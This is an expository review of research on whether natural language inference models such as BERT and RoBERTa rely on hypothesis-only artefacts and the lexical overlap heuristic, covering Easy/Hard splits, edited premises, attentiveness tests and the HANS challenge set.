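Román Jaimes trained one ELECTRA-Small model on SNLI hypotheses alone and another on complete sentence pairs. The first scored 61.6 per cent and the second 89.4 per cent. The second model might answer from the clue whenever a hypothesis contains one and compare the sentences only when it doesn't, or it might compare them every time. The clue and the comparison usually lead to the same answer on SNLI's own test set, so accuracy can't show which method the model uses.

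Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine teaching a person a task from examples that contain give-aways. If the teacher hides half of each example, the person has to use the give-aways, but a person who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that a model could do well while ignoring the premise. It doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, likewise treats success on part of the input as evidence that a cue exists, but not as evidence that models use it.

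Such success need not be shallow, either. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave reasoning models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. The models' written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question, which is a fairly reasonable strategy.

There is good reason to suspect that models that see both sentences still rely on artefacts. Feng and colleagues point out that learning algorithms are built to find recurring patterns, and can use an artefact as easily as a real linguistic clue. Researchers have to test each model to find out whether it does so.

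### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues ran the first widely used test. They split each test set into *Easy* examples, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got right, and *Hard* examples, which it got wrong. They then trained three high-performing networks of the time, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, on complete pairs from the ordinary training sets and scored them separately on the two subsets.

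| Model | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MNLI matched, Easy | MNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN, the best of the three, was wrong on 6.6 per cent of the Easy SNLI examples and 27.3 per cent of the Hard ones. The results on mismatched MNLI were almost the same as on matched MNLI. Gururangan's team concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". The gap in accuracy supports this conclusion better than their observation that most of the models' success came from Easy examples. That would be true of almost any model, since two thirds of SNLI's test examples are Easy.

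The gap could also arise if the examples that fastText misclassifies are harder for everyone, for instance because their labels are wrong. If a worker writes a hypothesis to be neutral but most checkers decide that the premise entails it, the example is labelled entailment. The hypothesis is still worded like a neutral one, so fastText predicts "neutral" and the example goes into Hard. If this explanation is right, Hard should contain a disproportionate share of doubtful labels.

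Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, checked 527 SNLI test pairs by hand, 176 of them Hard, and found that wrong labels were no more common among the Hard pairs. They judged the gold label wrong for 7 per cent of entailed pairs, 16 per cent of contradictions and 2 per cent of neutral pairs in the whole sample, and for 6, 10 and 1 per cent among the Hard pairs. The Hard sample has only about 60 pairs per label, and where the annotators disagreed they used SNLI's original five votes, which favours the existing labels a little. Even so, wrong labels don't look like the explanation.

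Ambiguity is harder to rule out. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier findings that NLI models do better on examples where annotators agree. *MERGE* (2025), a test built by replacing expressions in NLI problems, found high annotator disagreement on 66 per cent of the 30 original SNLI and MNLI problems that every model got wrong. In one, a man and a lady sign copies of books for people, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people at signings usually sign their own books, but nothing in the premise shows that the book is their latest. Only 16 of these problems came from SNLI, less than 1 per cent of those tested, while Hard is a third of the test set. Ambiguity may therefore explain the errors that every model made, but not a gap of 20 points.

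A model that was never trained on SNLI should not have learned the habits of its crowd workers, so the gap between its Easy and Hard accuracy might show how hard the Hard examples are in themselves. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) turned premises into pictures with an image generator and had GPT-4o judge the hypotheses against the pictures, with no task-specific training. GPT-4o also did considerably worse on Hard than on Easy. The team suspects that it relied on surface clues too. SNLI is public, so it may have been in GPT-4o's general training data, but a difference in difficulty alone would produce the same result. The team also found that a simple measure of word overlap between the sentences was more accurate on Hard than on Easy, so selecting against clues in the hypothesis can evidently leave a subset where a different shortcut works better. The samples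 are small, with 276 Easy hypotheses and 285 Hard ones.

The most informative evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who defined Easy and Hard examples differently from Gururangan. From their list of word patterns, they kept only those that predict one label more than 80 per cent of the time in SNLI's training set. A test example is Easy if every such pattern in its hypothesis predicts the gold label, and Hard if every one predicts a different label. For example, the premise entails the Hard hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", but "no" usually signals contradiction and "his way" usually signals neutral. Liu's Hard set contains only hypotheses whose clues are misleading, whereas Gururangan's also includes hypotheses with no particular clue, on which fastText guessed badly.

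| Model trained on SNLI | Full test set | Easy (Liu) | Hard (Liu) | Hard (Gururangan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 98.2% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 98.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% |

Better models do better on both Hard sets, but a gap remains on each. Accuracy is also lower where the clues point to the wrong label, as expected if the models use them. Liu's team gives the sizes of its SNLI subsets as 327 and 1,760, with wording that makes Easy the smaller one. That must be a mistake, because the patterns are right more than 80 per cent of the time, so Easy should be the larger subset.

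Liu and colleagues then retrained InferSent on two samples of about 22,000 SNLI pairs, each 4 per cent of the training set. One was random, and the other excluded every pair that contained any pattern on their full list, not just the strongest ones.

| Training data for InferSent | Easy (Liu) | Hard (Liu) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 93.8% | 48.7% | 45.1 |
| Pairs without listed patterns | 64.6% | 56.0% | 8.6 |

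Most of the gap between Easy and Hard examples disappeared when the model trained without the patterns, as Easy examples became much harder and Hard ones somewhat easier. If the Hard examples were merely more difficult, the gap should have remained large. So InferSent had learned to use the clues, and they led it to wrong answers when they pointed to the wrong label. InferSent is an old network and 22,000 pairs is a small training set, so the result may not hold for RoBERTa. DAM and ESIM behaved in the same way, though.

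### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

Researchers can test reliance more directly by keeping the hypothesis, with all its clues, and rewriting the premise so that a different label becomes correct. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger first ran a weaker test. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on complete pairs, and compared their confidence in the correct label. The model trained on pairs was more accurate (91 per cent against 70) and more confident in the correct label. The researchers concede that this may seem unsurprising, and the result doesn't rule out that the model uses the premise only when the hypothesis contains no clue.

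They therefore built a set of 600 edited examples, half of them from SNLI. To get examples likely to contain clues, they chose from test pairs that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model (fastText with access to both sentences) had labelled correctly. They sampled 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. One of them rewrote the premise, and the other labelled the new pair without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

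One of the pairs, with its premises slightly reworded, works like this.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A little girl in a pink hat is walking an ox in a lush green field. | A little girl is riding her ox in a desert. | contradiction |
| After | A little girl in a pink hat sits on an ox, which carries her across the middle of the Sahara. | A little girl is riding her ox in a desert. | entailment |

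A model that had learned to associate something in this hypothesis with contradiction would answer "contradiction" both times. Counting shared words would not help it either, because the premise contains six of the hypothesis's nine different words before the edit and six after it. To change its answer correctly, a model has to connect sitting on an ox that carries you with riding it, and the Sahara with a desert.

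The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited SNLI pairs. The rows give the label before the edit and the columns the new, correct label.

| Before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

The average is 73 per cent. The bag-of-words model scored 16 per cent, about half of what guessing would achieve, which confirms that the old clues remained and that the new premises had not introduced easy replacements. A RoBERTa model that did not use the premise would have scored about as low.

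The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 pairs right. Plots of its confidence show that it often still predicted "neutral". Neutral hypotheses usually add a detail, which the edited premise must supply for the pair to count as entailment. RoBERTa may have continued to treat that detail as a sign of a neutral sentence. It may also have classified the pair as neutral because the new premise didn't seem to fully establish the detail, and people find the border between neutral and entailment difficult too. With 50 examples, the accuracy could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, which is not enough to bring it level with the other label changes.

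The other 300 examples come from a dataset in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one, the premise describes a concert in the dark, and the hypothesis is that it takes place at night. The third sentence says that blackout curtains cover the windows, which weakens the hypothesis. After the edit, the hypothesis is that the concert takes place during the day, and the same third sentence strengthens it. RoBERTa scored 76 per cent when the edit turned a weakening sentence into a strengthening one and 75 per cent in the other direction, while the bag-of-words model scored 24.3 per cent with only two labels to choose from.

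The paper's title claims a little more than these results support. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise, but it scored 91 per cent on ordinary SNLI pairs and 73 per cent on the edited ones, even though the scores on edited pairs are the best of five training runs. Some of that loss may come from edited premises, such as one about oxen in the Sahara, that are unlike any of the Flickr captions in the training data. Some may come from clues that outweighed what RoBERTa got from the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model overcomes artefacts in many cases but not all.

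A larger set built on the same principle gives less encouraging results. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise SNLI premises so that each hypothesis also received the other two labels, and used 800 of the revised pairs for testing. For the hypothesis "He is fishing", the original premise describes an Indian man standing on the bank of a river, which neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In the revised premise he stands there "with only a camera", which contradicts it.

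It is possible to work out what a model blind to the premise must score on such a set. Suppose its accuracy on the original pairs is $a$. Where it was right before, it repeats its answer and is wrong on both revisions. Where it was wrong before, its answer matches exactly one of them. So

$$\text{accuracy on revised premises} = \frac{1 - a}{2}$$

Their hypothesis-only model scored 69.0 per cent on the original data, so its expected score on the revised pairs was 15.5 per cent, and it scored 15.4. BERT, trained on all of SNLI with both sentences, scored 90.4 per cent on the original data and 54.3 per cent on the revised pairs. If it ignored the premise, it would have scored only about 5 per cent on the revised pairs, so it does use the premise, but its accuracy still fell by 36 points.

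Not all of those 36 points measure reliance on clues. BERT trained on 3,332 pairs with revised premises reached only 66.3 per cent on this test, although it reached 72.2 per cent on the original data after training on half as many original pairs. The revised pairs therefore seem to be harder. The score also depends on which SNLI pairs a model trains on. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a BERT model trained on a selected part of SNLI scored 66.9 per cent on the revised premises. Srikanth and Rudinger used a stronger model and careful expert edits and got a higher figure still, so a single number for how far NLI models in general depend on clues would not mean much.

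### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Careful edits take time, and both of these studies used only SNLI for NLI. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea with what they call the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. They take each pair to which a model has answered "entailment" or "contradiction", replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example, and ask the model again. Two random sentences rarely have anything to do with each other, so the answer should become "neutral". For example, "The other men were shuffled around" might first appear with "The other men shuffled", and then with "The dog barked". The score is the share of answers that change:

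$$\text{attentiveness} = \frac{\text{swapped pairs on which the model changes its answer}}{\text{all swapped pairs}}$$

The team paired each hypothesis with five random premises. They left out pairs the model had first labelled "neutral", since that answer would normally still be correct after the swap. They replaced the premises rather than deleting them because the model had been trained only on pairs, so a strange answer to a hypothesis alone might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

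To check that swapping changes the correct label, they labelled 50 swapped pairs from each dataset. All 50 needed a new label in each of MNLI, WANLI (a newer dataset that workers and a language model wrote together) and RTE (a small, older dataset with two labels). In SNLI, neutral was the right label for only 70 per cent. Many SNLI captions mention a man, a woman or some people, and the dataset's convention is that both sentences describe the same scene, so unrelated captions can contradict each other. For example, a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person with a big bag on rough terrain. The team dropped SNLI, so the test has no score for a dataset with some of the strongest hypothesis clues.

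They fine-tuned twelve text models, base and large versions from six families, on tasks that involve two pieces of text. The table compares the best score of a model that saw only part of the input with the attentiveness of the models that saw all of it, leaving out those that had not learned the task.

| Dataset | Task | Best partial-input score | Majority rate | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
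| MNLI | NLI | 61.7% | 35.4% | 46.9–81.8% |
| WANLI | NLI | 55.7% | 48.3% | 97.8–99.8% |
| RTE | NLI | 63.2% | 52.7% | 97.0–100% |
| QQP | paraphrase detection | 78.8% | 63.2% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | paraphrase detection | 58.6% | 55.8% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading comprehension | 98.5% | 33.4% | 97.6–99.5% |

A hypothesis-only score is a poor guide to how much a model that sees both sentences relies on the clues. On most datasets where partial input gave little advantage, models were highly attentive to the full input. Where it gave a large advantage, attentiveness varied. SQuAD 2.0 has by far the largest advantage, yet its models almost always reacted when researchers changed part of the input. That advantage is somewhat inflated, because the "question-only" model still received a random passage with the correct answer inserted.

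Inattention to the premise is clearest on MNLI. When the premise was swapped for a random one, T5-1.1-base changed its answer least often, but it had barely learned the task and labelled only 60.9 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly. The other models changed their answers for 64.3 to 81.8 per cent of the swapped pairs, so even the most attentive kept its answer for nearly one in five. In five of the six families, the large version was more accurate than the base version but kept its answer more often. BERT-base kept its answer for 25 per cent of the swapped pairs, and BERT-large for 36 per cent.

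Some of this may come from labelling conventions. Vu and colleagues observe that SNLI's contradiction label can cover largely unrelated sentences, such as one about a surfer on a small wave and one about a woman trying to sleep on her bed. MNLI's makers used nearly the same procedure, so a model trained on MNLI might reasonably answer "contradiction" to any mismatched pair. If its first answer was also "contradiction", the test counts that as inattention, whether or not a clue in the hypothesis influenced the model.

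The team also tested *in-context learning*, in which a model receives a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. On MNLI, GPT-3 became more accurate but less attentive as the number of examples grew.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on MNLI | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have met MNLI during its original training and memorised some of it. That is plausible, since a model can hardly learn a long list of give-away words from nine examples. Several other models also became less attentive. With three examples in the prompt, Flan-T5-base's attentiveness fell from 66.5 to 48.6 per cent and T5-3B's from 70.5 to 28.3, though T5-3B's accuracy also fell, from 91.1 to 40.3 per cent. Only the larger Flan-T5 models, from a family trained on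 a large collection of tasks with instructions, held steady. Flan-T5-XL scored 98.9 per cent with no examples and 98.6 per cent with three. On RTE, GPT-3 stayed above 99 per cent throughout. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on the clues depends on the data and the set-up, which is a more cautious conclusion than Srikanth and Rudinger's.

A high attentiveness score is weak evidence of good reasoning. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic would pass, because random sentences share few words, but it would fail on HANS, whose examples have high overlap whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. A model can also learn to pass. Adding swapped pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5 to 99.7 per cent and left its ordinary accuracy unchanged at 89.3. This taught T5-large to recognise unrelated sentences, but it could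 still have used every clue when the two sentences were about the same thing. Adding such pairs to GPT-3's prompt raised its attentiveness by about ten points and lowered its accuracy by eleven.

### What each test can establish

Hypothesis-only training tests the dataset rather than a model that sees both sentences. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96 per cent on hypotheses written by language models, but rightly call it unclear how far such clues harm NLI models. A low score on Hard examples is evidence about a full-input model, but it needs a control for difficulty, such as Liu's retraining on data without the patterns. Edited premises can show that a model does not ignore the premise, as they did for both RoBERTa and BERT. They are less useful for measuring how far a clue sways a model that does use the premise, because the edits also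 change how difficult and how familiar the text is. Substituting a random premise is an easy way to detect a model that almost entirely ignores the premise, but a model that passes this test may still rely on the clues.

These tests change the premise, remove it, or sort existing examples, but none changes only the clue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this in another field by editing the record of an agent's run so that one cue moves while the error stays where it was. Any change in the judge's answer must then come from the cue. The equivalent in NLI would be to add or remove a give-away word in a hypothesis without changing the correct label. For example, "Nobody is awake" and "Everyone is asleep" mean much the same thing, but a model that relied on "nobody" might treat them differently.

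## What happens when the shortcut gives the wrong answer?

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the removal of clues from NLI examples. A language model rewrites a sentence pair until a suspected clue is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the sentences has not changed. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the label that goes with the clue, it was using the clue. They confirmed nine of ten suspected clues for BERT trained on MNLI and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap and negation were among the confirmed clues.

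An older method keeps the clue in every example but varies the correct label, so a model that relies on the clue gets a predictable half of the examples wrong. A test set built to make a shortcut fail is called a *challenge set*. The best known for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

### The three heuristics

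HANS targets the lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
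| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In the second premise, the words "the actor danced" appear consecutively but don't form a grammatical unit, because "the actor" is the object of "near". In the third, "the artist slept" is a complete clause, but "if" leaves open whether it is true. Every complete clause in a premise is also an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only the premise's words, so a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will fail on all three pairs.

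For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with words to make 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", producing examples such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They kept the categories separate, so no lexical overlap example also fits one of the narrower heuristics.

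"Right for the Wrong Reasons" introduces the HANS dataset, which uses a vocabulary in which every noun could plausibly do, or undergo, what the verb describes. Otherwise, a model could correctly label a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" just because the hypothesis is absurd. The dataset also uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the templates need. A model trained only on examples where "believed" takes a noun as its object would have little basis for learning that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer".

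HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these pairs. For example, if "the judge helped the actor", the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally take the sentence to imply that the actor didn't. To score a model trained on three labels, McCoy and colleagues take its top answer and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

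### Why MNLI rewards the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies, and counted how often it gives the right answer.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic is therefore right on 89 per cent of the pairs it covers, and the 261 pairs that contradict it make up about one in 1,500 of the whole training set. These pairs are also weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, while keeping the first. Few of the other 128 test word order as clearly as "A subcategory of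 accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

McCoy and colleagues expect the same of any dataset in which crowd workers write the hypotheses. Reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write a true hypothesis, but few workers would think to rearrange them into a false one.

### The 2019 results

They trained four models on MNLI. DAM compares words without regard to their order, ESIM reads each sentence in order, and SPINN combines the words of a sentence by following its grammatical tree. BERT, then among the best models for the task, was first trained on a large body of general text.

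| Model | MNLI test | Overlap, heuristic right | Subsequence, right | Constituent, right | Overlap, heuristic wrong | Subsequence, wrong | Constituent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing between the two labels would score 50 per cent everywhere. These models scored far lower where the heuristics fail, because they answered "entailment" to almost everything. BERT's six HANS figures average about 55 per cent, which looks like guessing, so examples where the heuristics work and examples where they fail need separate scores.

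BERT's few successes came from particular constructions. It correctly classified 39 per cent of the conjunction pairs, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and about half of the pairs in which the hypothesis is a clause that follows "if" or "unless". It scored 0 per cent on subject-object swaps. For example, it classified "The doctors visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors".

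People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they don't make these errors. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76 per cent on HANS, compared with 92 per cent for workers on MNLI in another study, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent on HANS. The workers were right on 75 per cent of the entailed pairs and 77 per cent of the non-entailed pairs, so overlap did not bias them towards "entailment". The HANS worker figures come from 95 participants, after McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 who failed simple control questions.

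### Is the data or the model to blame?

A model may fail on HANS because it cannot represent the grammar involved, or because it did not learn from its training that grammar matters for inference. McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data. Earlier work had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, and brief training on MNLI is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. Yet BERT scored 0 per cent on the HANS examples that swap subject and object. Architecture also matters somewhat, since SPINN did better than DAM and ESIM on the two narrower heuristics after the same training.

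To test the explanation, they added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8 per cent. BERT then scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99 and SPINN at least 90. The MNLI scores of BERT and ESIM rose slightly. DAM, which does not represent word order, scored only 26 per cent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4 to 66.0.

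Perfect scores after training on the same templates may only mean that the models learned the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained the models five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty templates and testing on those six. BERT's results were mixed.

| Template left out of training | Correct label | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, MNLI plus other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
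| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | not entailed | 18% | 84% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | entailed | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | entailed | 100% | 0% |

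BERT learned from other templates that word order can matter, and applied this to swaps it had not trained on. But when the "unless" and "because" templates were both left out of the same run, it rejected nearly every hypothesis from either. When the only passives left in its training data were non-entailed, it rejected all the entailed ones. In these cases BERT had replaced one shortcut with its opposite. On a separate dataset of comparisons (such as whether one cat is nastier than a dog), the extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

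*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) turns this kind of experiment into a general test. Researchers continue training a model on a small part of a challenge set. If its score rises, the original dataset probably lacked variety, and if it stays low, the model probably has a weakness. In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues point out that a rising score may only show that the model has learned the new dataset. They trained BERT on number comparisons, in which "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years", and it largely failed when the test numbers came from a different range.

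Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, answered this objection by building their extra examples from MNLI sentences instead of the HANS templates. They swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label neutral. A few examples of one construction should help with others if BERT already has the grammatical knowledge and only fails to connect it with inference, but it will need many examples of each construction if it lacks that knowledge.

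With 405 added swaps, about 0.1 per cent of MNLI, BERT scored 100 per cent on the HANS swaps. With 1,215, its accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent, and its MNLI score stayed at 84 per cent. Accuracy also rose on other constructions, from 41 to 89 per cent for pairs involving a prepositional phrase. Accuracy on passives reached only 13 per cent, although adding swaps helped there more than adding passives did. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had the relevant knowledge for most of these constructions but perhaps not for passives. The added swaps also made BERT less accurate on the overlap pairs that are entailed.

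When trained on MNLI alone, BERT seems to learn about word order from the rare pairs that break the heuristic. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those of highest overlap. Once the cuts reached 6.4 per cent, most pretrained models scored close to 50 per cent on HANS, but removing as many pairs at random did not cause this drop. These cuts included far more than the 727 pairs, so models must also learn from non-entailed pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

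Larger models learn more from these rare examples. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained several models on MNLI, tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS, and reported the medians of six runs.

| Model | Passes through MNLI | MNLI accuracy | HANS overlap, heuristic right | HANS overlap, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
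| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by the gap between the last two columns. Longer training shrinks this gap for BERT-base from 94 points to 19, but raises its average over the two columns only from about 50 to 53 per cent. The model had mostly learned to answer "entailment" less often, and could still barely tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-large could tell them apart with no training data beyond MNLI. So MNLI contains enough evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic for a strong enough model, and models' reliance on it can't be due to the data alone.

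### The same model trained a hundred times

The 2019 figures for BERT come from a single training run. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained network, changing only the random starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
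| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All non-entailed overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MNLI, any two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average, but on non-entailed overlap pairs one run could score eleven times as high as another. The 2019 paper's 0 per cent on swaps was therefore partly bad luck, though the runs' mean of 19 per cent is still far below chance. No run did well on passives, which fits Min and colleagues' suspicion that BERT lacks something it needs to handle them.

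Nothing in the MNLI scores would tell a developer which run to choose. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can settle on many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents decide between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in the same trained models. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions:

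$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If two models have found variants of one solution, mixtures of them should also do well on MNLI. Mixtures usually did well when both models had done well on the HANS overlap pairs, and also when both had done badly. Mixing a model that did well with one that did badly produced a model worse than either. The runs fell into two groups. The smaller group behaved as if sentences were unordered sets of words, while the larger was sensitive to grammar but tended to follow the constituent heuristic, which is a different shortcut. On a paraphrase task, models well inside one group stayed there as training went on, so more training would not have fixed all of them.

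The 100 runs shared one pretrained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this for a different task, using 278 models that differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. The models finished pretraining with similar scores, and most learned the later task well. Their median accuracy was 89 per cent on familiar data, but 216 of them did not generalise to unfamiliar data. When the researchers repeated only the later training for seven of the models, the best and worst models remained the best and worst.

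### How far to trust HANS

HANS sentences are artificial, and some are hard to read. Most readers have to reread "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who were paid there danced. Several subsequence templates come from research on sentences that mislead people, so a model's failure on them is weaker evidence of a crude shortcut than a failure on subject-object swaps. The sentences also look unlike the training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that paired sentences in its training set often have 20 or 30 words or word-pieces and share only one or two, whereas HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two.

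Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared non-entailed pairs from HANS with non-entailed pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

| Model trained on MNLI | Non-entailed, HANS | Non-entailed, high-overlap MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

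RoBERTa-large scores lower here than in Bandel and colleagues' table because these figures cover all three heuristics. Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two test sets to grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". The heuristic, then, does much less damage on ordinary text than on HANS.

However, the MNLI pairs are also an easier test because up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words can be new, and one new word such as "never" may be enough to give the label away. HANS hypotheses use only words from the premise, and a hypothesis-only model in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* scored between 48 and 50 per cent on the dataset's three parts, which is about chance. Rare grammar doesn't explain the errors on the swaps, which use very plain English sentences, or why nearly all of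 BERT's errors go in one direction.

Joshi and colleagues also object to treating overlap as a clue that a model should ignore. If the premise is "The actor paid the doctor", changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis usually changes the label, so a good model has to use information about which words the sentences share. The error is to treat shared words as *sufficient* for entailment. HANS tests for this error with pairs that all have high overlap, only half of which are entailed.

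Merging the neutral and contradiction labels is a smaller problem. A model that wrongly calls a neutral pair a contradiction still gets credit, so merging can only raise scores on the non-entailed half, where they were already close to zero. McCoy and colleagues also tried merging the labels before training, with similar results. But HANS scores cannot show whether a model that rejects a hypothesis does so for the right reason.

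A harder objection is that the test can require something that can't be learned from the training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that such a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation. RoBERTa-large's success suggests that MNLI meets this standard for lexical overlap. It is less clear whether MNLI does so for passives, so a low score on them may reflect the limits of MNLI more than those of the model.

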